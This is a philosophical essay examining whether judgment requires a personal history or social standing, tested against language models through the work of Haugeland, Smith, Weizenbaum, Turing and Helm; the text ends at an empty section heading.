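# Does judgment require a history and a place in a society? The case of artificial systems

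## What judgment is, and which kinds of history and society are in question

Judgment is deciding what is so, or what to do, in a particular case. A doctor judges that a rash is measles, and a magistrate judges that a driver was careless. Some philosophers and sociologists hold that nothing can do this unless it has the right sort of past, such as an upbringing or years of dealing with things, or the right place in a society, among people who can correct it and hold it to account. If they are right, an artificial system without such a past or place does not judge, however good its answers are. Their opponents think that people usually acquire the ability through upbringing and life among others, but that a machine might acquire it differently.

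Judgments are answerable to how things are. A doctor who diagnoses measles can be wrong, and whether she is depends on the patient's condition, not on her preferences. Someone who picks a favourite number also decides something, but that choice can't be correct or incorrect. Much of the disagreement is about whether a computer's outputs are answerable in this way, or only the people who rely on them are. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses "reckoning" for calculation, however powerful, that lacks commitment to the world it represents, and reserves "judgment" for something more.

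### Four senses of the word

To judge, in the least demanding sense, is to take something to be true. A woman who sees puddles outside and thinks it has rained makes a judgment in this sense, and she need not say anything or follow any procedure to do so. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that even simple animals do something like this. *The Deliberate Holding of Unproven Beliefs*, an essay on his views, quotes his remark that "perception involves judgment and the possibility of error". He saw the first acts of judgment in an animal's capacity to learn from experience.

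People also judge when they bring a case under a concept or a rule. A park bans vehicles, and the attendant has to decide whether a child's electric scooter is one. Often the answer is obvious and applying the rule seems automatic. When it is not obvious, a second rule about how to apply the first doesn't remove the difficulty, as Kant pointed out, because someone must then decide how to apply the second. *Judge AI* (2026), an experiment that compared GPT's decisions with those of human judges in a single legal case, uses this difference to propose that language models might serve as judges where rules apply mechanically and a social consensus supports applying them that way. Human judges can also depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. The experiment could not settle whether GPT or the humans had decided better, and *Judge AI* raises the possibility that nobody can know.

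Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the settled ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. It includes seeing when to depart from a rule. For example, a nurse whose frightened patient wants his test results explained has to decide how much to tell him now and how much to leave until his family arrives. She may do this very well without being able to state the principle.

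"Judgment" is also a word of praise. Edward Gibbon used it this way when he wrote that the emperor Gallienus's genius was "destitute of judgment". *The Deliberate Holding of Unproven Beliefs* groups Gibbon's remark with practical wisdom. The two are close, but it helps to separate them here, because this kind of praise and blame applies to people who already judge. Gallienus took things to be true, applied rules and made choices, many of them bad. A long list of a chatbot's blunders could therefore show that it has poor judgment without settling whether it judges at all.

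The same argument can be strong for one sense of "judgment" and weak for another. For example, it is fairly plausible that practical wisdom takes years of experience, but much less plausible that noticing the rain does.

### Three things "requires" can mean

The claim that judgment requires a history could mean any of three things. The examples of a kitchen knife and a banknote help distinguish them.

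Under the causal requirement, judgment in fact comes about only through a certain history or social setting. That background is not part of judgment itself, just as grinding generally makes knives sharp but is not part of their sharpness. If a factory accident produced a blade with exactly the same edge, it would cut equally well, and grinding would turn out not to be necessary. The causal requirement could well be true, as a finding of psychology or a lesson of engineering. It gives a reason to expect a system without the required background to fail, but little reason to deny that the system has judgment if it already performs well.

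According to the constitutive requirement, a history or a social setting is part of what judging is, so nothing without it could judge. Banknotes have a similar requirement. A forger might match the paper, ink and metal thread exactly, but the result would still be a forgery, because part of being a banknote is having come from the central bank. A constitutive condition can also concern the present. When a country withdraws an old issue, the notes stop being money because they have lost their standing in a present practice, even though their paper and origin have not changed.

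According to the evidential requirement, we could not be justified in attributing judgment to a thing without knowing its history or social setting. A shopkeeper looking at a superb forgery cannot tell by inspection that it is fake and would have to learn where it came from. A cook can test a knife by cutting something, but if the knife is still in its sealed packet, she has to go by the maker's name. Judgment may be like the sealed knife, in that the ability is all that matters but a short trial does not reveal it.

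The philosopher Paul Schweizer made a proposal of this evidential kind in 1998. He was responding to Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Schweizer held that we rely on humanity's long record of achievement when we credit an individual human with intelligence. Machines would need a comparable record, with languages, treatises, symphonies and games of their own, before any one machine's behaviour could be evidence of intelligence in the same way. The entry replies that it is not at all clear that we credit one another with intelligence for this reason. That seems right about daily life, since children credit their playmates with intelligence before they know of any such record. Schweizer's defenders could still say that the record justifies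 the practice, even if children pick it up without knowing the justification.

The constitutive claim does not entail the evidential one. People are justified in accepting banknotes without tracing them because forgeries are rare. Similarly, someone who thinks that history is part of judging can treat good performance as a sign of the right history as long as the two occur together, as they nearly always do in humans. Language models show good performance without the usual history, so the inference needs a new defence before anyone applies it to them.

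### Which past, and which society

"History" is also a loose word. At least five different things go under it in this debate:

- Causal contact with things. Someone who has handled and tasted lemons has a word "lemon" that connects to lemons through those encounters.
- Selection, meaning a past in which features stayed or disappeared according to how well they did something. Hearts pump blood, and their having done so is why animals still have them.
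- Personal experience, which is what an individual has lived through and learned from. A midwife who has attended a thousand births has it, and a student who has read about a thousand births does not.
- A biography that one answers for. The man who made a promise last spring is the man whom others may now hold to it.
- A community's tradition. A judge in a common-law country draws on centuries of decisions that she did not live through.

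A person or system can have some of these five without the others. A newborn child has a long history of natural selection behind it but almost no experience. A carpenter with severe amnesia may keep the skill he gained from experience but no longer be able to answer for his past. An argument about judgment therefore needs to be clear about which of the five it relies on, because showing that a system lacks one does not show that it lacks the others.

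Ties to a society also vary. Someone who grew up in a village and now lives alone on an island had an upbringing in a society but no longer participates in one. A newcomer on her first day at a foreign law firm participates in the firm, where colleagues can correct her and clients can complain, but she was not brought up there. A scholar who knows Roman law only from books has a borrowed tie to the Roman jurists, whose texts shaped his thinking but who cannot tell him when he has misread them.

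A language model's most obvious social tie is borrowed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes models that train on law, religious teaching, political quarrels and personal testimony, yet occupy no single human position and lose nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear. The paper leaves open whether this breadth produces a form of impartial ethical reasoning or only an average of the opinions in the corpus, expressed in the universalistic language that training rewards. Unlike the model, the scholar of Roman law also has a society of his own, where he learned to read, argue and take correction from living people before he opened the *Digest*. A mind with only the borrowed tie would be something new, and examples from human life are a poor guide to it.

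### The form of the sceptical argument

With X standing for whichever history or social tie a sceptic has in mind, the argument runs:

1. Nothing judges unless it has X.
2. This system lacks X.
3. So this system does not judge.

The conclusion follows if "judge" keeps the same sense throughout. A sceptic who defends the first premise for practical wisdom, and then concludes that a model cannot even judge that it is raining, has switched to a different sense of the word. The kind of requirement also matters. If a history and a place in a society are required only as causes of judgment, the system may itself be the counterexample. If they are required only as evidence of judgment, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that we are not yet entitled to say that the system judges.

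An opponent can dispute either premise. They can dispute the first by arguing that X is only the usual route to judgment, or that only some kinds of judgment require it. Philosophers usually press this objection by describing a creature that lacks X and still seems to judge, and the sceptic replies that it only seems to. The opponent can dispute the second by arguing that the system does have X, in an unfamiliar form. Perhaps training is a history, or the correction that a model receives from its developers is a kind of upbringing. The sceptic replies that this is the wrong kind of history or upbringing.

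To keep both premises, sceptics need a version of X that a language model lacks but everyone who obviously judges has, and much of the debate comes down to the difficulty of finding one. Suppose X is contact with things. If any causal chain counts as contact, the first premise is easy to accept, but a language model then seems to have X too, because people who had seen lemons wrote the sentences about lemons in its training text. If the contact must be through one's own senses, training on text does not count, but the first premise becomes doubtful, because historians make judgments about ancient Carthage, which they cannot have seen.

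In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments of this kind, which they call the etiological strategy. These arguments appeal to a model's causal history to undermine the case for describing it in mental terms. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that such an argument needs both a strong claim about the history a mind must have and evidence that the model lacks that history, and that both are contested. They start from the view that if something behaves as if it has beliefs, we should treat it as having them until we find a reason not to. This puts the burden of proof on sceptics, and some will not accept it. They also limit their defence to states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as belief and desire. Their case extends fairly well to taking something to be true, which is close to belief, but it gives less support to the idea that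 a model might have practical wisdom.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a recent version of the sceptical argument. It argues that human judgments express what people care about, and that people lose relationships and livelihoods through their mistakes, which gives their decisions a sense of accountability. A language model, it argues, has no such stakes, and its "judgment" is simply its probabilities for the next piece of text. These are two separate arguments. The one about stakes fits the schema, with X as a life in which errors have consequences for the one who makes them. The one about probabilities concerns how the model works now, so it would apply whatever the model's past. It is also incomplete, because on one level of description a human judgment involves only the firing of neurons, and few people conclude that it is therefore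 not a judgment.

How a thing works inside can still matter. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, nicknamed Blockhead, that finds each of its replies in a table covering every possible conversation. Most people deny that Blockhead thinks because it only looks up its replies, regardless of who compiled the table or when. Nobody could build such a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation that a table for fifty conversational exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries. Language models do not look up their answers in a complete list.

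### How a language model is made and run

The second premise depends on facts about the system. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers 2023) defines language models as systems that assign probabilities to sequences of text, and large language models as those that do this with giant artificial neural networks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network an immense body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network produces a probability for every possible next token. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to make that token more probable. After enormously many adjustments, the network can continue a recipe, a court opinion or a lovers' quarrel. Pretraining favours true statements over false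 ones only so far as truth helps to predict what people wrote. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that such training aims precisely at imitating human language, but treats it as a separate question which abilities a network may acquire along the way.

Post-training turns this text-continuing network into one that converses, follows instructions or carries out tasks. Developers train it on examples of good replies so that it produces similar ones. People or other models also rate alternative replies, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether code runs correctly, and the reward depends directly on that check. With these ratings and checks, training no longer depends only on resemblance to human text.

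When people use the finished model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Every conversation starts from the same weights, and many run at once on separate copies. In each, the model can draw only on its weights and the text of that conversation. When the conversation ends, nothing of it remains in the network, though developers may later use records of it for further training. Developers can also add a memory, typically notes that software saves and gives back to the model on a later occasion, and tools that let the model search, run programs or control other equipment. Chalmers calls systems with such additional capacities LLM+, or extended language models. "This system", in the sceptic's second premise, could therefore refer to the fixed weights, to one conversation, or to a model that has worked with the same notes and the same colleagues for a year. The last of these has at least the beginnings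 of a biography, while the weights have only a training history.

### Turing and Weizenbaum

The idea that a mind needs other people to develop appeared in artificial intelligence almost from the start. Turing wrote in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" that an isolated person develops no intellectual power, and that people need to be among others and absorb their techniques over their first twenty years or so. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* records that the report remained unpublished during his lifetime. Turing compared an infant's cortex to an unorganised machine that training gradually organises, so he proposed to educate machines in a similar way.

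That is a causal requirement in the terms above. Society supplies techniques, and Turing did not suggest that a machine that acquired the same techniques another way would lack them. His 1950 test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, fits this reading because the interrogator sees only the answers and learns nothing about where either player came from. The test is consistent with his argument two years earlier that intelligence arises through history, if we separate the causal claim from the other two.

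Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, took a darker view. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it startled him how readily people confided in it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, a contrast that owes much to Hannah Arendt. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, shows Weizenbaum quoting her verdict on the American officials who made policy in the Vietnam War, who "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum extended her complaint from people to machines. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he denied that "judgment" was the proper word for a decision that logic alone produces and that could have only one outcome. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes his distinction between deciding, a computational activity that someone can program,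 and choosing, which is the product of judgment.

The point about a single outcome no longer holds up well, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same question can get different answers, and nobody thinks that this randomness turns calculation into judgment. Weizenbaum's argument about history is better. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had read the book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and said that he saw no way to set a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He claimed that a computer's "socialization", by which he meant its acquiring knowledge from its experience with the world, must differ from a human being's, and that its intelligence must therefore remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs.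 This thesis is narrower than the sceptical argument needs. A different upbringing gives a reason to expect different judgment, but concluding that a computer has no judgment at all requires a further premise.

Weizenbaum's practical conclusion did not depend on that premise. He wrote in the book that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may even reach correct ones, but that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would reach their decisions on bases that no human being should accept. In an earlier article from 1972, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he had raised a worry closer to social standing, that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", there is nobody to dispute it with and no basis on which to challenge it.

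## Commitment to the world: Haugeland and Smith

Weizenbaum expected a computer's intelligence to be alien to ours because its upbringing would be different. The American philosopher John Haugeland complained more bluntly, in a 1979 essay that Lemelin (2025) revisits in *Haugeland’s understanding*, that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Forty years later Smith made the same idea central to his contrast between reckoning and judgment. Both men thought that a thing can judge only if it commits itself to getting the world right. Both also brought in history and community, and it matters whether their arguments need them.

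### Thoughts that can be wrong

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A shopping list is about eggs and milk, and a chart is about a stretch of coast, but only because people write and read them that way. Haugeland called this aboutness derivative, since it comes from something that already has it. Aboutness that does not come from elsewhere is original. Some aboutness must be original, because if all of it were derivative, there would be nothing to derive it from. Haugeland's essay *Authentic intentionality* (2002) begins by applying this to artificial intelligence. Thinking is always about something, so anyone who holds that thinking is computation has to find aboutness in computation too.

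The symbols in a chess program stand for bishops because programmers and players treat them so. Haugeland wanted to know what a system would need in order to have meaning of its own. He sketched his answer for Costas Pagondiotis in an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). Filled out from his book *Having Thought*, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thought is about something only if it can be wrong about it, in a way that depends on the thing itself.
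2. Thoughts can turn out wrong only for a thinker who rules out some combinations of findings as impossible.
3. Ruling them out means nothing unless the thinker insists on resolving a conflict when one appears.
4. To insist on this is to take responsibility for getting things right.
5. So thinking whose meaning is not borrowed requires a thinker who can take responsibility.

The first step is hard to deny. Praising a chart for getting the coast right would be empty if nothing could count as getting it wrong. Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates the second step. Someone sees what he takes to be a deer in the distance, walks closer and finds a cow. The two sightings conflict only because he holds that deer do not turn into cows; otherwise he could accept both and conclude that the deer had become a cow. Given that standard, his later views of the cow "gang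 up on" the one distant view of the deer, as Haugeland put it, and show it to be a mistake.

If the walker dropped the standard whenever his sightings clashed, he would never catch himself in an error, because he would conclude that deer sometimes become cows. The third step therefore requires him to insist on the standard. Haugeland's illustration was science. A theory allows only some of the results that experiments could produce, so scientists who test it risk getting a result that forces them to revise something. Astrologers, he said, do not take this risk. Someone who did not care about conflicts between theory and results could not be a scientist.

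Haugeland denied that agreement among people could settle whether a judgment about objects is correct. A community's customs settle what counts as a proper greeting, so its members cannot all be wrong about that. But a whole village could mistake distant cows for deer.

The fourth step is the one I would expect an engineer to resist.

A car's navigation system compares satellite signals with the turning of the wheels and discards a reading that puts the car in a lake. It resolves conflicts between readings without taking responsibility for anything. Haugeland could answer that the engineers hold the standard and the device only applies it. That seems right about navigation systems, but it leaves open what a machine would have to do for the standard to be its own.

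### Two kinds of responsibility

As part of his answer, Haugeland distinguished two levels of responsibility, which the history of astronomy illustrates. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from its predicted path, they insisted that theory and observation must agree, looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. This is ordinary responsibility, which Haugeland thought drives most research. Mercury strayed too, but the planet astronomers proposed as the cause did not exist, and physicists eventually gave up Newton's theory of gravity for Einstein's. The deeper responsibility is to face the possibility of losing a theory in this way. Haugeland connected it with what Martin Heidegger called authenticity.

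A thinker with existential commitment, in Haugeland's sense, holds to her understanding of the world stubbornly enough for its failures to show, but will give it up if they persist. Giving up at the first difficulty would make her like the walker who lets deer turn into cows, while a crank would never give up. Haugeland thought the choice was personal because the scientist's identity is at risk along with the theory. "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" he asked, in a passage Lemelin quotes.

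Jackman objects that on this account the deepest standards can never be false. They can only stop working, and then the thinker gives up one game and starts another. Suppose we discovered that all the animals we call cats had always been robots. Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats, while most of us would say that we had been wrong about cats. The objection matters because a thinker can be committed to a game without being committed to the world. But it does not defeat the argument, because Haugeland could allow that the standards themselves can be right or wrong, and a thinker would still need to be ready to revise them.

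His case against computers is weaker than his case for responsibility. He told Pagondiotis that people can refuse to follow rules they are given, whereas a machine cannot refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He considered the reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule, and called it absurd, "and even vile". But his comparison mixes two levels. A person can refuse an order even though her neurons always follow the laws of chemistry, and a language model can turn down a user's request even though it Carries out its arithmetic without fail. The model's refusal may be only a trained habit with no conscience behind it, but we can't determine that from the fact that the hardware always executes its program.

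### Reckoning and judgment

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019) that a reckoning system may manipulate its representations superbly, but does not hold them to account or defer to the world when the two disagree. He defined judgment in the book as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. He summarized the book's argument in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American.

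Smith's best example is a coffee cup on his desk that seems to leap two inches into the air by itself. Since cups do not leap, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk or that an earthquake was under way. He would treat the appearance as evidence of a mistake and try to find it. As in the case of the deer and the cow, the standard is firm enough to overrule what the observer seems to see. If he could find no mistake, he might have to change how he divides up the world.

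Smith called this dividing up "registering", by which he meant finding the world intelligible as objects with properties and relations. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, reports Smith's example of counting islands. The number of islands off a rocky coast depends on how much detail one includes, and the rocks alone do not determine whether a small outcrop counts as an island. A sailor and a tax inspector might reasonably count different numbers. Smith held that our interests, projects, culture and communities partly determine how we register things.

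Smith thought early AI researchers handed their programs a world already sorted into objects. Deep-learning systems start with masses of detail, such as the pixels of a photograph, and either learn to sort it themselves or copy labels that people have supplied. Smith regarded this as a strength, but he thought the systems could not ask whether a way of sorting did justice to the world. He compared them to a child looking after other children. If there is a catastrophe, the child may protest that he did everything he was told, whereas we expect an adult in charge to notice what nobody thought to mention.

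Smith also held that a system with judgment must be vulnerable to real threats and must care about what it is thinking about.

### Do most people meet the standard?

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objects that this is a highly idealized standard, even for humans. Smith admits that people often fall short of it. If they do, their capacity for judgment alone is a poor reason to leave decisions to them. Pamuk would want to know how often they exercise it well, and whether a person's failures do more harm than a machine's. She also suspects that definitions of intelligence change as machines improve. People in the eighteenth century took feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but calculation later came to be seen as mindless once machines could do it.

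Smith replies that judgment is what thinking should aspire to, and that people who complain about the state of public debate show that they still recognize the standard. This defends judgment as an ideal, but it does little to settle which things judge at all, because a system that falls short of the ideal may be in the same position as most of us.

The trouble arises partly because Smith uses "judgment" in two of the senses that section 1 separated. In passages that Keer quotes, he says that judgment is understanding "capable of taking objects to be objects", and also that it is what we find missing when we say that someone lacks judgment. The emperor Gallienus may have lacked judgment in the second sense, but he certainly had it in the first, since he could tell a chair from a description of a chair. Smith's demand for ethical seriousness fits practical wisdom much better than it fits ordinary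 judgments, such as noticing that it has rained.

Haugeland was more careful about how many people must meet the standard. He told Pagondiotis that original intentionality requires the deeper responsibility "at least sometimes and in some people". One reading is that everyone needs the capacity but few have occasion to use it. This is plausible, since ordinary people do give up cherished views, as when a father finally accepts that his son was telling the truth. A sceptic about machines would then have to show that they lack the capacity, not just that they sometimes fail to use it.

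Alternatively, a few people's responsibility might support everyone else's thinking. Most of us talk about electrons without being prepared to rebuild physics. If our thoughts about electrons can rest on the physicists' commitment, a sceptic needs to explain why those of a language model, which learned from the same physicists' writings, cannot.

### What caring would have to be

Another objection is that we have no clear understanding of what caring about the world would mean. David Chapman, a writer on AI and philosophy, raised it in a comment on Keer's review, though he still thought that AI systems did not care about the world.

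If caring about the truth means behaving in certain ways, such as checking surprising results, looking for the source of a conflict and accepting unwelcome evidence, then a machine could care, and engineers could try to build one that does. If caring is a feeling, Haugeland's five steps don't show that a thinker must care, since none of them mentions feelings. They show at most that a thinker must insist on resolving conflicts, and an accountant tracing a missing forty pounds can do that without feeling anything about it.

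Haugeland's defenders can reject the choice. The accountant's diligence is part of a larger pattern in which she would be embarrassed if the books were wrong, relieved when they balanced and angry with a colleague who had falsified them. The philosopher Bennett Helm argues that for something to matter to someone is for them to have a rational pattern of emotions like this about it. On his view, caring is more than any one piece of behaviour, and a person can care about something while feeling nothing about it at a given moment.

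This is the best answer available, I think, to the charge that caring is empty.

 

This has a drawback, because Helm takes emotions to be felt evaluations, which makes feeling part of the pattern of concern again. Someone who wants to exclude machines on these grounds has to show either that machines cannot feel or that they lack the pattern. The argument from error shows neither. It also allows for a system with the whole pattern of concern and no feelings, and Haugeland's five steps give no reason to deny that such a system would be committed.

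### Language models and the tests they pass

Haugeland's 1979 essay set out several things that a reader of ordinary language must be able to do. Lemelin goes through them with language models in mind and concedes that the models now appear to satisfy all but the last:

- Their outputs must make consistent sense, as a chess player's moves must make sense given the position on the board.
- They must have common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader has to know that the raincoat was wet. ChatGPT got this right and explained why the other reading would be odd.
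- They must grasp a whole situation, as readers of a detective story do when they reinterpret an early clue in the light of what might have happened.
- They must care about who they are. Haugeland thought that only a being like this could care about guilt or folly, and that "only such a being can read".

This is a large concession. In 2006 Haugeland called the older AI programs' results on problems of relevance "never better than dismal". One such problem was working out that the pen in "the box was in the pen" is probably a playpen. Lemelin notes that longtime researchers of common sense in machines, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, have accepted that language models overcame the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from sentences like the one about the raincoat.

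Lemelin holds that the models still do not understand. He argues that in human understanding, caring transforms the first three abilities rather than simply being added to them, so what a person does with a sentence is different in kind from what a model does with it. He rejects the familiar comparison with birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but in different ways.

Lemelin may be right that caring is involved throughout human reading. A woman reading a letter from her estranged sister already cares as she makes sense of the sentences. But this only shows how people understand, and he would need a further argument to show that nothing else counts as understanding. He also needs the premise that models do not care. To support it, he points to their indifference to the consequences of what they write, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's death. Harmful replies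 are serious, but careless people also cause harm, and we do not infer that nothing could matter to them.

AI performance has improved greatly since Smith's book came out. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) lists gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, predictions of protein structure and fluent conversation. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved long-standing open conjectures in research mathematics. Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, counts the achievements on her list as reckoning. Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to address what building judgment would involve, and Mitchell says this is still true.

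Smith's distinction allows for all this. He set no upper limit on reckoning, and he expected AI to be as consequential as the Scientific Revolution. Even the greatest mathematical discoveries would not show that a system has something at stake, because a proof is valid whether or not its author cares about it, but they do show that a system can find and correct its own errors over long, difficult work, which is a good part of what Haugeland meant by ordinary responsibility.

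But if Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment can accommodate any performance, it gives little guidance about performance. Smith wrote that he was terrified that people, unduly impressed by reckoning, would come to expect human thinking to be more like it, and that they would rely on reckoning in situations that require genuine judgment. Pamuk points out that he does not say how to recognize those situations. In 2019 one might have identified them as the tasks at which machines fail, but machines have since come to fail at fewer tasks. The coffee cup example suggests a better test, which is to give a system evidence that conflicts with its whole way of describing a problem, without telling it so, and see whether it repairs a reading, distorts the evidence or looks for a better description. Repeated failure would support Smith's view, though success would not prove that the system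 cared.

His last book, *Computational Reflections* (2026), was published after his death and concerns the foundations of computing. In a draft from late 2024, Smith argued that computing is inherently about the world and subject to norms that come from it. If a payroll program changes "5,000" to "4,000" in Robin's record, a full account has to include the drop in her pay as well as the change in a data structure. An adding machine that gets sums wrong is a bad one because its symbols stand for numbers.

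This is consistent with the earlier book, although it makes even a payroll program answerable to how things are. The draft says that facts about users and their purposes help to fix what a program's symbols mean, so the program's aboutness is at least partly borrowed. Robin can say that the payroll is wrong, but the program has no view about whether it is. Smith also wrote that no AI will truly understand programming until it knows the difference between numerals and numbers. He does not seem to have thought this condition impossible to meet, since he wrote of the next generation of AI taking on programmers' skills.

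### Does commitment take a past?

Smith described judgment as "forged over thousands of years" and in diverse cultures. As history, this is surely correct, since standards of evidence, courts and laboratories took a long time to develop, and no individual could have invented them all. But it is a causal claim, and a being that received the results would not have to repeat the process, just as children do not.

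The role of culture in registering comes closer to a constitutive requirement for judgment. If a community's projects help to determine what counts as an island, then someone with no connection to any such projects could not judge that there are six islands in the bay. But this requirement concerns what a judgment is about more than whether the judge is committed. And "our interests" can explain some of what Smith attributes to culture. A solitary animal that needs dry land, for example, would have its own reasons to sort rocks from islands.

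Haugeland's five steps do not rule out a rescue robot being committed on the day it is built, if finding survivors matters to it, whatever mattering requires. The robot could already have working senses, a plan of the building it must search and a body that a falling beam could destroy. It would distrust a sensor that reported a solid wall where it had just walked, and it would abandon the plan if it turned out to be for a different building.

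Lemelin's reading of Haugeland gives time a larger role. A being that cares projects itself into a future, and it also starts from inherited circumstances that it did not choose, which Heidegger called thrownness. The robot did not choose its plan, language or task either, so it has an inheritance even though it had no childhood. It needs a future in which it could keep or break its commitment more than it needs a past. A couple are committed to each other on their wedding day, though their friends may wait years to see how seriously they meant it. Similarly, a long record would be good evidence of the robot's commitment, but not part of the commitment itself.

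Much here depends on the supposition that something matters to the robot, and Haugeland and Smith have somewhat different requirements for that. Smith wanted the system to be vulnerable to real threats. For Haugeland, as Lemelin explains, the loss at stake is the collapse of a way of making sense of things, and of oneself along with it. Haugeland did not mean biological death, so a robot that merely protected its battery would not qualify, and a system without a body might. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), drawing on Heidegger and Haugeland, argues that with enough time we might make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to finitude and to a complex world. Haugeland himself was confident in 2006 that computational machines could not give a damn. In his 1979 essay, he had said only that machines "at present" lacked any personality.

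### Can one be committed alone?

Haugeland thought existential commitment is fundamentally individual. A scientist may have to give up a theory that all her colleagues still accept, and nobody can do it for her. Helm argues that this individualism cannot account for the public, shared world she is committed to.

An imagined astronomer who answers to nobody else illustrates the difficulty. She insists that her theory and her observations must agree, but when the work becomes tiresome she lets herself off, and nobody has the standing to object. Her insistence begins to look like a mood rather than a commitment. In Helm's view, we can take responsibility for our understanding of the world only because others can hold us responsible for it. They do so through emotions such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and trust, and we respond with emotions such as guilt. On this view, our commitment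 is therefore joint, and we owe it to one another as well as to the world. Helm writes that being the kind of knowers we are depends on our capacity to value truth collectively and to hold each other responsible to it.

If this is right, judgment has a constitutive social requirement, and having something to lose is not enough for the robot to meet it. Haugeland's worry that a whole community could be wrong would remain, but Helm does not need to say that the community decides what is true. The members of a surgical team can be jointly committed to getting a diagnosis right, and a junior doctor who thinks they have all got it wrong appeals to that commitment when she speaks up. Her dissent is easier to explain if her colleagues already owe her a hearing.

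A harder case for Helm is the last astronomer alive after a plague. She could still fudge her figures, and that would still be cheating. Helm holds that a person can develop and sustain the capacity for responsibility only as a member of a community. So the survivor may have the capacity only because she once belonged to a community, and she might lose it in time. But while she has it, she is responsible even though nobody is there to hold her responsible. This suggests a weaker requirement, that a thinker be the kind of being others could properly hold responsible, whether or not anyone is there to do it. The robot might meet this requirement on its first morning if it could understand a reproach and act on it.

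Developers often correct language models in training, and users often correct them in conversation, but joint commitment would require more than receiving correction. A model that apologizes for an error has produced the words that go with guilt. It would also have to take more care next time, protest when a colleague was careless with the evidence, and withhold trust from someone who had misled it. People, in turn, would have to treat its protests as requiring an answer from them. For now, when a model gives bad advice, people mostly direct their indignation at the company that runs it.

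## Learning to judge cases by experience

A rescue robot could be fully committed to finding survivors on its first morning and still send people under an unsafe beam. A firefighter who has spent twenty years in collapsed buildings notices that a stairwell is about to give way, often before she can say how she knows. She would say that nobody learns this from the manual. Many people who doubt that machines can judge have this kind of skill in mind. They think that deciding particular cases well takes years of practice.

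Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people become good at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom. He explained that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and that people learn particulars through experience, which takes time. He added that the young can repeat truths that come from experience, but without conviction. He advised taking the unproved opinions of experienced people as seriously as proofs, because "experience has given them an eye".

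A language model looks like an extreme case of Aristotle's clever youth. It can prove theorems, and it can repeat what experienced people have said on almost any subject. But his observation about the young does not by itself show that a model cannot judge cases. The full argument needs three premises:

1. Rules never settle every case, because someone has to decide how they apply.
2. The skill of deciding how they apply comes only from practice on cases.
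3. The practice must be one's own.

If all three are true, nothing can judge particular cases well without a personal history of judging them. The argument is about practical wisdom and applying rules, not simpler judgments such as noticing that it is raining.

### Why rules run out

Kant argued for the first premise in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He wrote that a doctor or a judge may have many excellent rules in his head and still stumble in applying them. A rule for applying those rules would itself have to be applied, as noted in section 1, so no number of further rules would end the regress. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instruction, and that examples help by sharpening it.

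American law has a good illustration, which Posner and Saran (2026) used to test language models in *Silicon Formalism*. When an accident involves several states, courts in South Dakota apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. They consider where the injury happened, where the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. If two friends from Nebraska crash in Kansas, some of these factors point to Nebraska and others to Kansas, and the list gives them no weights. Even if it did, a judge might still have to decide whether a man halfway through moving house lived in Nebraska. Aristotle made a similar complaint about the advice to follow the right rule, calling it true but "by no means clear".

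Kant's regress shows that anyone who applies rules must at some point apply one without consulting another. (Wittgenstein later used a similar regress to ask what makes an application correct.) But Kant's regress doesn't show where this ability comes from. Kant thought it was partly inborn, and that no amount of schooling could make up for its absence. The regress also doesn't distinguish people from machines. A pocket calculator adds without consulting a rule about how to apply the rules of addition, because its makers built its circuits to add.

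### From novice to expert

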